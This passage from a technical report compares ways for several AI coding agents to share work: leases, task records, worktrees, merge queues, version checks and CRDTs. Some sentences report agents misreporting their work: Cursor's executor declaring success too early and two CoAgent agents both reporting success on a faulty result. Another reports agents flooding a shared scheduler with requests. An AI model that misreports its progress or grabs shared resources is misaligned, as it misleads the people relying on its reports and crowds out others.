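Reservations can cause a deadlock when agents need more than one thing at a time. Suppose Ana's agent reserves `contacts.py` and then finds that it also needs `card.py`. Ben's agent has reserved `card.py` and now needs `contacts.py`. Each agent waits for the other to finish, so neither ever does.

In a puzzle that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1965, five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left, nobody can pick up a second one, which programmers call a deadlock. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested copies of a language model as the philosophers, acting at the same moment and without messages. The share of runs that ended in deadlock ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players that acted at random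 deadlocked in 13.3% of runs, which is too close to GPT-5.2's result to conclude that GPT-5.2 did worse. The scoring was strict, because a run counted as a deadlock as soon as every fork was taken and nobody could eat, even though players were allowed to put their forks down.

The usual solution to this puzzle in software is for everybody to reserve things in the same fixed order, such as alphabetically. Both agents then have to reserve `card.py` before `contacts.py`. Whichever gets `card.py` can then reserve `contacts.py`, while the other agent waits without holding anything the first one needs. Hasan and BusiReddyGari gave Gemini a related rule, in which even-numbered philosophers reached to the right first and odd-numbered ones to the left, and it had no deadlocks in 20 runs. It also had none when it was told to sometimes wait a turn or two before reaching. Such waits matter for leases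 because, although expiry will eventually break a deadlock, two similar agents that try again at the same moment may get stuck in the same way.

Starvation is a different problem, in which one agent keeps being refused access while the project as a whole moves forward. This can happen when a busy agent keeps renewing its lease, or when other agents are always quicker to ask. Asking more often makes the problem worse. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get their jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. A waiting list that serves agents in the order they arrive avoids this race.

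### Why leases need a record of finished work

A lease prevents two agents from doing the same task at the same time, but not one after the other. For example, Ana's agent reserves the failing test at 10:00, repairs it by 10:20 and releases the lease. At 10:25, Ben's agent, which is still working from an older copy of the project, finds that nobody has reserved the test. It takes the lease, as it should, and repairs the test again.

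Sarkar developed grite, an open-source task tracker for agents, and used it to measure how much this matters. Grite keeps a list of events inside the Git repository, separate from the project's own files. Each entry records which agent did what and when, such as taking a lease or closing a task. Agents share the list along with the code when they exchange changes, so they don't need a central server.

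The experiment compared three arrangements for up to 32 agents sharing a fixed pool of tasks. In the first, agents picked tasks freely. In the second, an agent had to take a lease on a task before starting it, and looked for another task if the lease was refused. In the third, agents also checked a shared record and skipped any task that was already finished. The agents were simple scripted programs, not language models, and their tasks were abstract units of work that involved no real code.

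| With 32 agents | Share of completed work that was duplicate | Conflicting edits | Different tasks finished per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
| Leases only | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Leases and a record of finished tasks | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

Leases alone removed about two thirds of the conflicting edits, cases where one agent's entry about a task replaced another's, but most of the completed work was still duplicate. Adding the record eliminated the duplicates, and the agents finished more than three times as many different tasks per round as they had without coordination.

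In a second run, Sarkar made the agents compete harder for tasks, and leases alone looked even worse. Agents repeated a finished task 36 times without coordination, 180 times with leases only and never with both leases and the record. The leases-only group also had 128 cases of starvation, against 12 with both. These are raw counts, so they can't be compared with the percentages from the first run, and part of the difference between groups could come from one group completing more work overall.

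The result of zero duplicates follows almost directly from the experiment's design, since a scripted program told to skip finished tasks always does so. A language model might overlook the record or forget to update it, and Sarkar says the exact figures will differ for real agents on real projects. Sarkar also concludes that leases and a shared record are both necessary, but no group had the record without the leases. Such a group would still produce some duplicates, because two agents can start an unfinished task together, though the experiment doesn't show how many. It does establish the gap in the logic of leases, which doesn't depend on how capable the agents are.

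If the record of tasks is an ordinary file that every agent rewrites, one agent can overwrite another's changes. Grite stores each change as a separate event, so if two agents add different labels to the same task at the same time, it keeps both labels.

Claude Code has a feature that works much like Sarkar's third arrangement, for teams of agents that one person starts. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, every task on the team's shared list is pending, in progress or completed, and a file lock prevents two agents from claiming the same task at once. The feature is experimental, and according to the manual, agents sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, which blocks any tasks that depend on it until somebody corrects the list.

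When agents work for separate principals, it can also be hard to recognise that two tasks are the same. In Sarkar's experiment, every task had a fixed identity. In the contact program, Ana might ask for a list that ignores capital letters while another user complains that "de Vries" is in the wrong place. Both want the same repair, but this isn't clear from their wording. Many projects keep a public list of numbered problem reports, and reserving report 57 is much clearer than reserving "the sorting thing". That only works if both principals' requests lead to the same report.

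### How sixteen agents shared out a compiler

The best-known example of agents reserving their own tasks is an Anthropic experiment in which Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler. The experiment took two weeks, almost 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, and produced 100,000 lines of code. No agent was in charge, and the agents could not message each other. Each one worked on its own copy of the repository and mostly chose whatever seemed the most obvious next problem. Anthropic's later observations suggest that agents choosing this way are likely to pick the same problem.

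The agents avoided duplicating work by using a folder called `current_tasks`. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file to the folder, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, and sent it to the shared repository. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the second agent's file because its copy of the repository was out of date. That agent then fetched the latest version, found the first agent's claim, and picked another task. When an agent finished, it merged its work with everyone else's and deleted its file. Other agents could still tell that the task was done because a test that had failed before would now pass.

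This worked well as long as there were hundreds of failing tests, since each agent could claim a different one. Later, when the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent took a different existing program, such as the database SQLite, and tried to get it to compile. The method failed on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. As mentioned earlier, all 16 agents hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. The locks still worked, but compiling the kernel was one enormous task that revealed one bug at a time, so the agents had nothing else to claim.

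Carlini solved the problem by creating separate tasks. GCC, an established compiler, could already compile the kernel correctly, so a new test program used it for most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and used the agents' compiler for the rest. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, the test program recompiled some of those files with GCC and tested again, until it had narrowed down the bug's location. Because each agent had a different random selection, each found different bugs. Some bugs appeared only when the agents' compiler handled two particular files together, and finding those pairs required additional tests.

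Carlini similarly used randomness to speed up testing, by letting agents run a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could notice when it had broken something, but different agents got different samples and together covered more of the tests. Random sampling differentiated the agents by giving each one a different view of the project, whereas the Leader and Follower labels in Yuan and colleagues' experiment failed to differentiate them.

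The locks did not prevent all duplication, because two agents with different tasks may need the same small helper function and each write their own. Carlini found that language models often rewrite code that already exists in the project, and assigned one agent to find and merge the duplicates.

### Why Cursor gave up on locks

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had a much worse experience with locks. In January 2026 it published an account of its attempt to have hundreds of agents build a web browser (Lin, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*), and later a more detailed one (Lin, *Towards self-driving codebases*). The team went through five main designs.

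| Design | How agents got their tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared file with a lock | Agents of equal rank chose for themselves and noted it in the file | Most time went on waiting |
| Shared file without a lock | The same, but a write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it | Less waiting, but agents were still confused and avoided hard tasks |
| Planner, executor, workers and judge | An executor handed out work from a finished plan, and a judge decided whether to go round again | The slowest worker held everything up, and the plan could not adapt |
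| Continuous executor | One agent planned and handed out work without a break | It had too many duties, stopped agents for no reason and declared success too early |
| Planners and sub-planners | Each planner divided up its own part of the project for workers | About 1,000 commits an hour at the peak |

With the first design, 20 agents got about as much done as one to three would have. Agents kept the lock for too long or forgot to release it. Some crashed while holding it, some tried to take a lock they already had, and others changed the file without taking the lock at all. More detailed instructions didn't help.

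Carlini's agents may have done better partly because each lock covered only one task. Each task had its own small file, so claiming one didn't stop other agents from claiming another. Cursor's agents shared a single lock on the file that listed everybody's work. If each agent holds such a lock for a third of its working time, the group can't get more done than three agents would, however many join. Cursor's figures are consistent with agents holding the lock for at least that share of their time.

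Replacing the lock with optimistic concurrency control, the second design in the table, reduced the waiting but didn't change which tasks the agents chose. With no one responsible for the whole project, they made small, safe changes and left the difficult parts alone. Measuring duplicate work doesn't capture this problem with letting agents choose their own tasks, since a group can avoid all overlap and still leave the most important task undone. In the later designs, planners assigned the tasks, so workers no longer had to compete for them.

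Lin's account is a company's description of its own project, and it doesn't compare the designs under equal conditions. The team also changed its instructions during the project. Still, the account shows that the problem Carlini had with the kernel can recur even with planners. When Cursor required every commit to be free of errors, one small mistake could halt the whole project, and many agents would rush to fix it and get in each other's way. The team found it better to let a few errors through and trust that some agent would soon fix them.

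Cursor also chose to tolerate some duplicate work. Two agents occasionally rewrite the same piece of code, and Lin considers the simpler system worth the extra tokens. That is reasonable when repeating a task only uses more tokens and whoever pays for them benefits from the simpler system. Having agents reserve tasks before starting makes more sense when a duplicate would mean a second flight booking, or a volunteer having to review two strangers' pull requests for the same task.

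## Does it work to give each agent its own copy and merge later?

The usual way to keep agents from overwriting each other's work is to give each one its own copy of the project. Each agent works on its own branch and opens a pull request when it finishes. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* calls worktrees, which provide these separate copies, the cornerstone of parallel agent work in 2026. With separate copies, conflicts appear at the merge instead of silently corrupting files.

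### What a separate copy isolates

A copy can be a worktree, a clone (a complete copy of the repository) or a container (a closed-off environment on the same machine with its own file system).

| Arrangement | Separate for each agent | Still shared |
|---|---|---|
| Worktree | Project files, the current branch, the list of changes for the next commit | The repository's history, branches and settings, and everything else on the machine |
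| Clone | All of the above, plus history, branches and settings | The online repository that receives the commits, and the machine's ports, programs and databases |
| Container | All of the above, plus installed programs and usually ports | The online repository, and any database, account or outside service that nobody has duplicated |

By default, Git refuses to open the same branch in two worktrees, so two agents can't accidentally commit to one branch. But worktrees share branches and similar records, with a few exceptions listed in Git's manual. The stash, where Git keeps unfinished changes that a user sets aside, is not one of those exceptions. If Ana's and Ben's agents use two worktrees of one repository, Ben's agent can mistakenly retrieve changes that Ana's agent set aside.

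A new worktree also lacks files that Git doesn't track, such as installed libraries and the `.env` file where many projects keep passwords and addresses. Anthropic's manual page on worktrees explains how to copy such files into each new worktree automatically. But if the copied file contains the address of a test database, the agents will all still share that database.

The same page describes two other gaps. Claude Code stops an agent in a worktree from using its editing tools on the main copy, but it doesn't track which files a terminal command writes, so an ordinary copy command can still change the main copy. Claude Code also skips fetching the latest main branch for a new worktree if anyone has fetched it in the past 24 hours, so an agent may start from a version almost a day old. Its branch is then more likely to conflict with newer ones.

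### How a merge queue works

A merge queue tests branches in combination before they reach the main branch. GitHub's *Managing a merge queue* describes the procedure:

1. A pull request that has passed its own tests joins the end of the queue.
2. The queue creates a temporary branch with the latest main branch, every pull request ahead in the queue, and the new one.
3. The project's tests run on that temporary branch.
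4. If they pass, the changes go into the main branch. If they fail, the queue removes the pull request, rebuilds the temporary branches of all those behind it, and tests them again.

Suppose Ana's agent renames the function `find_contact` to `get_contact` and updates every line that calls it. Ben's agent adds a page of birthday reminders, which calls `find_contact`. Chloe's agent replaces an icon. All three pull requests pass their own tests and merge without text conflicts. They join the queue in that order.

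| Temporary branch | Contents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's | Main, Ana | Passes |
| Ben's | Main, Ana, Ben | Fails, because the new page calls a function that no longer exists |
| Chloe's | Main, Ana, Ben, Chloe | Of no use, because it contains Ben's change |
| Chloe's, rebuilt | Main, Ana, Chloe | Passes |

Ana's and Chloe's changes reach the main branch, and Ben's agent has to correct one word and queue again. If Ben's pull request had come first, it would have passed and Ana's would have failed, because her agent could not have updated a page it had never seen. Neither agent made a mistake, but whichever one queues later has to make the repair.

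Each failure also costs test time. If n pull requests are in the queue together and each independently has probability p of failing, every failure sends all those behind it back for another test. The expected number of test runs is

n + p · n(n − 1)/2.

Twenty pull requests take an average of 29.5 runs if 5% fail and 58 if 20% fail. Moving an urgent pull request to the front also adds runs, since GitHub then has to rebuild everything already in progress.

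A merge queue also catches only the errors that the tests catch. It would have accepted the Z-to-A list that puts "de Vries" before "Zhang", because neither agent's tests covered that combination.

Agents could avoid most of this by working one after another, but they would lose much of the speed. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* simulated different schedules for 19,397 real pull requests from 97 repositories. Running them strictly in turn meant that no two open pull requests edited the same file, but the median repository needed 167% more time. With advance information about which ones would overlap, a scheduler needed 33% more. A realistic scheduler, which predicted overlaps from the information available when each pull request opened, removed a median of 92% of them for 65% more time.

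### Does a managed team do better with separate copies?

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) describes a system in which a manager agent assigns tasks to "engineer" agents, each working in its own worktree. The manager works out which parts of the project depend on which. It assigns a task only once everything the task depends on is in the main branch, and it tries to give closely linked files to the same engineer. Each engineer runs the relevant tests and commits its result, which the manager then merges. If there is a textual conflict, the engineer that made the commit fetches the latest main branch, resolves the conflict and submits again.

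The researchers compared this team with a single agent on two sets of problems. Commit0-Lite consists of 16 Python libraries with missing code, and the score is the share of tests that pass. In PaperBench, agents write code to reproduce 20 research papers, and a language model grades the code. The team had four engineers on Commit0-Lite and two on PaperBench.

| Model and problem set | Single agent | Team | Team's cost | Team's running time |
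|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Commit0-Lite | 53.1% | 59.1% | 4.3 times | 2.3 times |
| MiniMax 2.5, Commit0-Lite | 42.3% | 57.0% | 2.8 times | 2.5 times |
| GLM 4.7, Commit0-Lite | 42.9% | 46.5% | 2.9 times | 1.6 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, PaperBench | 57.2% | 63.3% | 2.0 times | 1.2 times |
| MiniMax 2.5, PaperBench | 10.5% | 36.1% | 2.4 times | 1.2 times |
| GLM 4.7, PaperBench | 38.0% | 45.4% | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |

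The team scored higher in all six comparisons, and only GLM's gain on Commit0-Lite could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.095). The two largest gains, 25.6 and 14.7 points, were both MiniMax's, and these are the ones highlighted in the paper's summary. The other four were between 3.6 and 7.4 points. The 25.6-point gain was large mostly because the single agent had done so poorly, scoring zero on 13 of the 20 papers.

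The team was also slower every time, although its engineers worked in parallel. Geng and Neubig point out that merging still happens one commit at a time and has to wait for tests. Giving the single agent twice as many steps barely helped and sometimes lowered its score.

These results reflect the manager's planning as well as the separate copies. To isolate the effect of the copies, the researchers also ran a team whose engineers shared one folder and were told to stay out of each other's files. On Commit0-Lite, that team scored 56.1%, halfway between the single agent and the team with separate copies. On PaperBench, it scored 55.5%, slightly below the single agent and well below the 63.3% with separate copies. Separate copies seem to matter more when it is hard to tell beforehand which files each task will need.

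This evidence is only suggestive, because results vary a lot between repeated runs. On a library called minitorch, the same team passed 8.7% of the tests in one run and 34.3% in another. The difference arose mainly because the manager in one run never assigned a file that much of the library depended on. A difference that large on one library changes the Commit0-Lite average by 1.6 points, about half of the 3-point gain from worktrees.

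Separate copies didn't make up for a bad division of work either. On the library simpy, four engineers with different files scored 92.1%. With eight engineers, the manager assigned several of them different functions in the same file, and the score fell to 44.3%.

Using a team may help less with newer models. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) compared how well single agents and agents that could start sub-agents built whole programs. On randomly chosen tasks, sub-agents added about 1 to 5 points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost, and a single agent did as well or better for the same money. On 16 hard tasks, the average gain fell from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol, which checks its own work for longer before it stops. The sub-agents all worked in one folder, so the study doesn't test separate copies. *When Sub-Agents Work in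 Parallel* also found that sub-agents helped most on long tasks and multiplied token use by 1.41 to 3.31.

For Ana and Ben, who have an agent each and no manager, the comparison with a single agent decides little.

### What happened when 80 agents built a game

Anthropic tested what agents do when they have to divide the work themselves. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, which isolates even more than a container does, and each group shared a forum and a repository. All the agents in a group used the same model, and Anthropic tried five models.

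The instructions came in three versions. One told the agents to form teams and work together, another specified the teams (such as programming, artistic direction and play-testing), and the third made one agent the "CEO" and told the others to take assignments from it. Changing the model made a large difference, but changing the instructions made little.

Anthropic measured what share of the pull requests the group had merged by the end, and how much the agents worked on the same files. For each file an agent has worked on, the code-sharing score is the proportion that other agents wrote. The agent's overall score is an average of these, in which a file counts for more if the agent wrote more of it. For example, suppose an agent works on three files of 100 lines each and writes all 100 lines of one, 50 of another and 10 of the last. Its score is

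(100 × 0 + 50 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.9) / 160 ≈ 0.21.

An agent that never touches a shared file scores 0. One that only makes small additions to other agents' files scores close to 1.

| Models | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Few in large groups | Agents worked on the same files |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Most | Very little |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

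With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 group opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 group opened 980, but they closed only a few of them. The pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had far fewer conflicts because the typical agent wrote nearly all of each file it worked on. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and shared files, though its code sharing was high only relative to the other models.

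None of this produced a good game. With every model, the games ran at a speed that didn't suit people, had confusing interfaces and were very hard to learn. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in games, so it is little evidence of how well the parts fitted together. But it does show that a high merge rate doesn't guarantee a good product.

### Is staying out of each other's files a form of coordination?

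Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview "solved" the problem of conflicts, using quotation marks because the models did so by hardly working together. That seems a little harsh, since giving each part of a program one owner is ordinary good practice. The successful four-engineer team did this on simpy, and Anthropic recommends it to customers in *Parallel sessions and subagents*, a course for programmers. The course advises them to split work into tasks that touch different files, and to run tasks that share files one after another in a single session.

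In both of those cases, however, somebody divides the work with the whole project in mind. Agents that just keep to their own files may never have agreed on how the files should connect. The merge rate doesn't measure whether they agreed, since 80 agents that each wrote an unrelated file would merge everything without conflict.

Avoiding another agent's code can make a problem harder to find. If Ben's agent puts its Z-to-A sort in a new file, the code-sharing score is 0 and the merge is clean, but the list still mishandles capital letters. Editing Ana's line would at least have caused a visible conflict.

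Keeping agents apart works well when their tasks are independent, or when they have first agreed on the interfaces between them. Otherwise it only prevents textual conflicts. Sonnet 5's results are more encouraging for people like Ana and Ben, whose requests may involve the same few lines. But Sonnet 5's agents had a shared goal and a forum to discuss it in, and Ana's and Ben's agents have neither.

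### What late merging puts off

Tools can detect textual conflicts before the final merge. In the records behind *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling*, a trial merge on a local copy took a median of 0.02 seconds, so a tool could test all 45 pairs among ten branches within seconds every time an agent commits. The paper concludes that when trial merges are this fast, checking every pair makes more sense than predicting which ones will conflict.

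Semantic conflicts have no such shortcut, and they can accumulate while agents work separately. In a companion to their test with Django's helper functions, Xia and colleagues varied how many helpers changed without the agent seeing it, from none to four. When the changes were renames or added arguments, the number of failures after the merge always equalled the number of changed helpers, though the task made any other result unlikely. Giving the agent a description of the finished changes, about 130 tokens long, cut the average number of failures from 2.50 to 0.04.

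Late merging also delays the choice between two designs. *Claim Plane* (2026) argues that worktrees keep files separate but don't establish that two planned changes are compatible, and that an agent may have used much of its budget before anyone discovers a conflict. It proposes that agents declare their intended changes before writing anything.

Sometimes a team plans to choose between designs late. *Spec-Driven Development* describes a team that gives one specification to three agents in separate worktrees and then picks or combines the results. That team has accepted the extra work of producing three designs, whereas Ana and Ben would be producing two without knowing it.

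Suppose Ana's agent moves the contacts from a text file into a database, while Ben's agent builds a feature that copies the text file between a user's devices. An hour later, each has a finished pull request that passes its tests. The agents could have agreed on one way to store contacts with a few messages at the start. Now one of them has to redo an hour's work, and with a merge queue it will be whichever finished second, even if its design was better.

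## Can several agents safely edit one live copy?

A project can let all its agents edit the same live files, instead of giving each one a copy, and put software between the agents and the files. That software can reject a write based on outdated information, merge simultaneous edits automatically, or decide beforehand whether two planned edits may go ahead together.

### Refusing a write that is out of date

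Optimistic concurrency control lets agents edit without locks. Each write carries the version number it started from, and the system rejects the write if the file has changed since. In the earlier example of a lost update, both agents had read version 7 of the contact list code, and Ana's agent saved first. With this check, the system would have rejected the save from Ben's agent, which would have had to read version 8 and redo its edit. According to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), this kind of check is already available for web requests and in Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines.

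Checking only the file that an agent is about to write isn't enough. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, ran two agents with separate tasks on a live Kubernetes system where a faulty update had left three services on a bad version. The first agent listed the affected services and began repairing them. The second had to create a trial copy of one of those services, but it looked up the current version before the repair and so built the copy from the bad version. The first agent had made its list before the copy existed, so it didn't repair the copy. Both agents reported success, and neither had overwritten anything. If they had worked one after the other, in either order, the trial copy would have ended up on the good version.

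### How STORM checks what an agent has read

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, describe a system called STORM that checks every file an agent has read. It gives each file a version number and keeps a list S, for each agent, of the files the agent has read and their versions at the time. A write is valid only if

v_read(g) = v_now(g) for every file g in S.

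Liu and colleagues call this local state consistency. Only the files the agent has looked at need to stay unchanged while it thinks.

A write can fail the test in two ways. In a direct conflict, another agent has changed the target file, as in the example of version 7. In a stale dependency, the target file is unchanged but another file on the list has changed. Suppose Ben's agent reads `contacts.py`, where `find_contact` returns a dictionary, and starts writing `card.py` to match. Meanwhile, Ana's agent makes the function return a list. STORM then refuses the write to `card.py`.

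When STORM refuses an edit, it sends the agent the target file's current text, a summary of what changed in it, and a list of the other files that are out of date. It also briefly reserves the target file for that agent, because two agents could otherwise keep invalidating each other's work.

Agents can tell from version numbers that something changed, but not why. STORM's agents therefore put a one-line note above every block of code they write, giving their name and the code's purpose. Other agents keep the notes and can see what each block is for without exchanging messages.

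### Does STORM do better than separate copies?

Liu and colleagues used the same two problem sets as Geng and Neubig. A manager agent divided each job among up to four engineers on Commit0-Lite and two on PaperBench.

| Model and problem set | Single agent | Team with worktrees | Team with STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Commit0-Lite | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus, Commit0-Lite | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
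| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Commit0-Lite | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, PaperBench | 68.7% | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus, PaperBench | 47.7% | 51.6% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, PaperBench | 62.9% | 55.8% | 66.5% |

STORM beat worktrees in all six comparisons. But on Commit0-Lite, a single agent did better than STORM with two of the three models. STORM comes first with every model if all tests count equally, but then a few libraries with thousands of tests dominate the score. With Qwen, for instance, the pass rate on one such library, babel, rose from 3.6% to 74.2%.

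The worktree team also did worse here than in Geng and Neubig's experiment, where it beat a single agent on Commit0-Lite with every model. Different models and settings may explain this, but some of STORM's lead could come from a weak baseline.

The notes seem to have mattered more than the version check. Without them, Sonnet's score on Commit0-Lite fell from 82.5% to 70.9%, cutting the lead over worktrees from 18.7 points to 7.1. If all tests count equally, STORM passed 46.2% with notes and 26.6% without them, against 24.6% for worktrees. No worktree team left the same notes, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would help agents with separate copies.

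STORM was expensive. Sonnet's whole Commit0-Lite run cost about $66 with a single agent, $212 with worktrees and $292 with STORM, based on the costs listed for each library. The running times add up to about 6.5, 8.6 and 13 hours. Letting the manager use eight engineers instead of two raised the score from 71.3% to 87.1%, but it also raised the cost from $199 to $429.

Version checks cannot fix a bad division of work. On the chardet library, a single Sonnet agent passed 99.7% of the tests, while the STORM team passed 22.1%.

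### What refusals cost and what they miss

Agents tend to read widely, and each extra file makes a refusal more likely. The earlier formula for lost updates extends to an agent that has read n files. If other agents save each file once every m minutes on average and T minutes pass before the write, the chance that at least one file has changed is

P = 1 − e^(−nT/m).

With m = 100 and T = 5, P is about 5% for one file and 63% for 20 files. Most of those changes will be unrelated to the agent's edit. STORM rejects a write even when another agent changed only a different function in the same file, so a file that every agent edits becomes a bottleneck.

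A refusal can force an agent to repeat minutes of work. Lyu and colleagues measured this on ten workloads designed to make agents collide. Their version of optimistic concurrency control restarted an agent's whole task after a conflict, averaging 0.95 restarts per trial. Compared with running the agents one at a time, it used 1.83 times as many tokens and was slightly slower. Agents with no coordination were fast but passed only 13% of trials. STORM should lose less work per refusal, since it rejects a single write and the agent keeps everything else.

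CoAgent avoids most restarts by notifying an agent when something it has read changes. The agent decides whether the change matters and, if it does, repairs only the steps that depended on it. Every tool must also register a way to undo each write, so that the system can reverse writes made in the wrong order. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents in turn and used 15% more tokens, with a success rate within 5% of the one from running them in turn. It relies on the agent's judgement, and agents using an inexpensive DeepSeek model misjudged whether a notice was relevant in 5% of trials.

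A system can also avoid needless refusals by testing a specific fact instead of a version number. For example, a booking agent could ask the calendar to accept an appointment only if 3 p.m. is still free, regardless of other changes to that day's schedule. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* treats the choice between the two tests as the open question for agent systems. Testing a specific fact works only if someone can say in advance which fact matters.

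The check misses some stale information. STORM tracks what agents do through its own editing tool, but it detects file changes made with terminal commands only afterwards. In one test of *S-Bus*, the version check could observe only 26.1% of the agents' reads. Khan found a gap even where the system records reads. One agent wrote a ticket, a second read it and passed the case on, and then the first rewrote the ticket. The second agent had acted on the old text but had written nothing, so the system had no write to refuse.

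Two new files can also be incompatible even when neither write is stale. If Ben's agent writes `card.py` before `contacts.py` exists, and Ana's agent never opens `card.py`, STORM accepts both writes.

### How a CRDT merges simultaneous edits

A conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT, refuses nothing. It is a data structure whose copies converge to the same state whatever order edits arrive in, and some shared text editors use one so that people can type at the same time. A typical CRDT for text works like this:

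1. Every character gets a permanent identifier, made from its writer's name and a counter.
2. An insertion names the character it follows, such as "after Ana-12", instead of a position such as "at character 40", which would shift as others type.
3. A deleted character stays in the structure as a hidden marker, so that later insertions can still refer to it.
4. If two writers insert text after the same character, every copy puts the insertions in the same order, for example by the writer's name.

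Any two copies that have received the same edits therefore contain the same text, and neither writer's insertion is lost. If Ana's and Ben's agents each add a line at the same spot, both lines remain, one above the other.

The merged text may still make no sense. Both agents might insert their option between the brackets of `names.sort()`. A CRDT can then produce

```python
names.sort(key=str.lowerreverse=descending)
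```

which Python can't run. Git would have stopped and reported a conflict. Here at least the error is obvious. It is harder to notice when both agents need a small function that prepares names for comparison and each writes one:

```python
def sort_key(name):          # Ana's agent
    return name.lower()

def normalise(name):         # Ben's agent
    return name.strip().lower()
```

The merged file contains both functions, and the program runs. But only Ben's function removes stray spaces, so two parts of the program may treat " Zhang" differently. Anyone who later fixes one function may not know the other exists.

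### CodeCRDT: faster on some tasks, slower on others

*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) tested shared editing with up to five agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.5. One agent wrote an outline with gaps marked "TODO". The others claimed gaps and filled them in, watching the shared document for changes instead of messaging each other. The study ran each of six small web-programming tasks 50 times with agents working in parallel and 50 times with agents working in sequence.

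| Task | Time in sequence | Time in parallel | Change in time | Change in code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 45.5 s | 35.9 s | −21% | −11% |
| Registration form | 56.1 s | 52.2 s | −7% | +10% |
| Markdown editor | 69.3 s | 64.3 s | −7% | −12% |
| Pomodoro timer | 56.3 s | 76.5 s | +36% | +82% |
| Dashboard | 64.4 s | 83.2 s | +29% | +98% |
| Algorithm visualiser | 66.4 s | 92.6 s | +39% | +189% |

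Parallel work was 13.1% slower overall. Pugachev notes that the slow tasks also produced far more code, and that five of the six tasks were faster per character. But speed per character matters little to someone who wanted a timer and had to wait longer for one with nearly twice as much code. When Claude graded the results, the parallel versions scored 25% higher for performance and 7.7% lower for code quality, and the total scores were almost the same.

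The CRDT never failed to merge, but Pugachev estimated that 5–10% of runs had clashes in meaning, such as duplicate declarations. This estimate is unreliable because it comes from inspecting 60 of the 600 runs, and the same passage gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones.

The method of claiming gaps also has a weakness, because two agents could fill the same gap. An agent writes its name beside a gap, waits 50 milliseconds, and starts work if its name is still there. But Pugachev reports that updates take a median of 50 milliseconds to reach other agents, and one in twenty takes more than 200, so each agent could see only its own name.

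### AgentRoom: do claims matter more than merging?

*AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) adds explicit coordination to a CRDT. Its agents share live files and have tools to claim a file, see what others have claimed, and post progress messages. If two agents try to claim the same file, the second gets an error. Like most leases, however, a claim is only advisory.

The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 on four programs: a login system, an online marketplace, a financial ledger and a trading platform. Agents commonly failed by writing a bare skeleton and quitting. This happened in 40 of 131 runs with single agents (31%) and 5 of 94 runs with pairs in AgentRoom (5%). Pairs used twice as much computing, though, and a second agent might prevent some of these failures even without the tools.

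Cho and Lee compared several set-ups on the ledger to find out which part of the system helped. Claude graded the code from 0 to 1, and a separate test started the saved programs and checked ten functions.

| Set-up | Quality, Sonnet | Quality, Haiku | Working functions, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents with separate folders, combined at the end | 0.456 | 0.383 | 1.00 |
| Single agent | 0.544 | 0.530 | 3.67 |
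| Two agents with shared live files | 0.575 | 0.657 | 4.91 |
| The same, with instructions to cooperate | 0.588 | 0.579 | 4.70 |
| The same, with tools for claims, status and messages | 0.669 | 0.662 | 5.06 |

With Sonnet, the tools added 0.081 and the instructions only 0.013. Cho and Lee conclude that explicit coordination matters more than either the CRDT or the extra agent. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Each shared set-up had only 7 to 14 runs, and the statistical range for the tools' effect includes zero. Haiku did about as well with shared files alone, and when the programs actually ran, the tools made almost no difference. No set-up had claims without a CRDT, so the experiment can't show how much the merging contributed.

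The poor result for separate folders is weak evidence of how well Git would work. When both agents had written a file with the same name, the experiment kept only the newer one and discarded work that a Git merge would have combined or reported as a conflict.

Breaking the rules about claims didn't seem to hurt quality. Across 65 runs, quality averaged 0.58 when every changed file had been claimed and 0.67 when at least one change was unclaimed. In one run, an agent fixed a faulty line in another agent's file because it was holding up everyone's tests, and apologised in the shared log. A strict lock would have prevented that fix.

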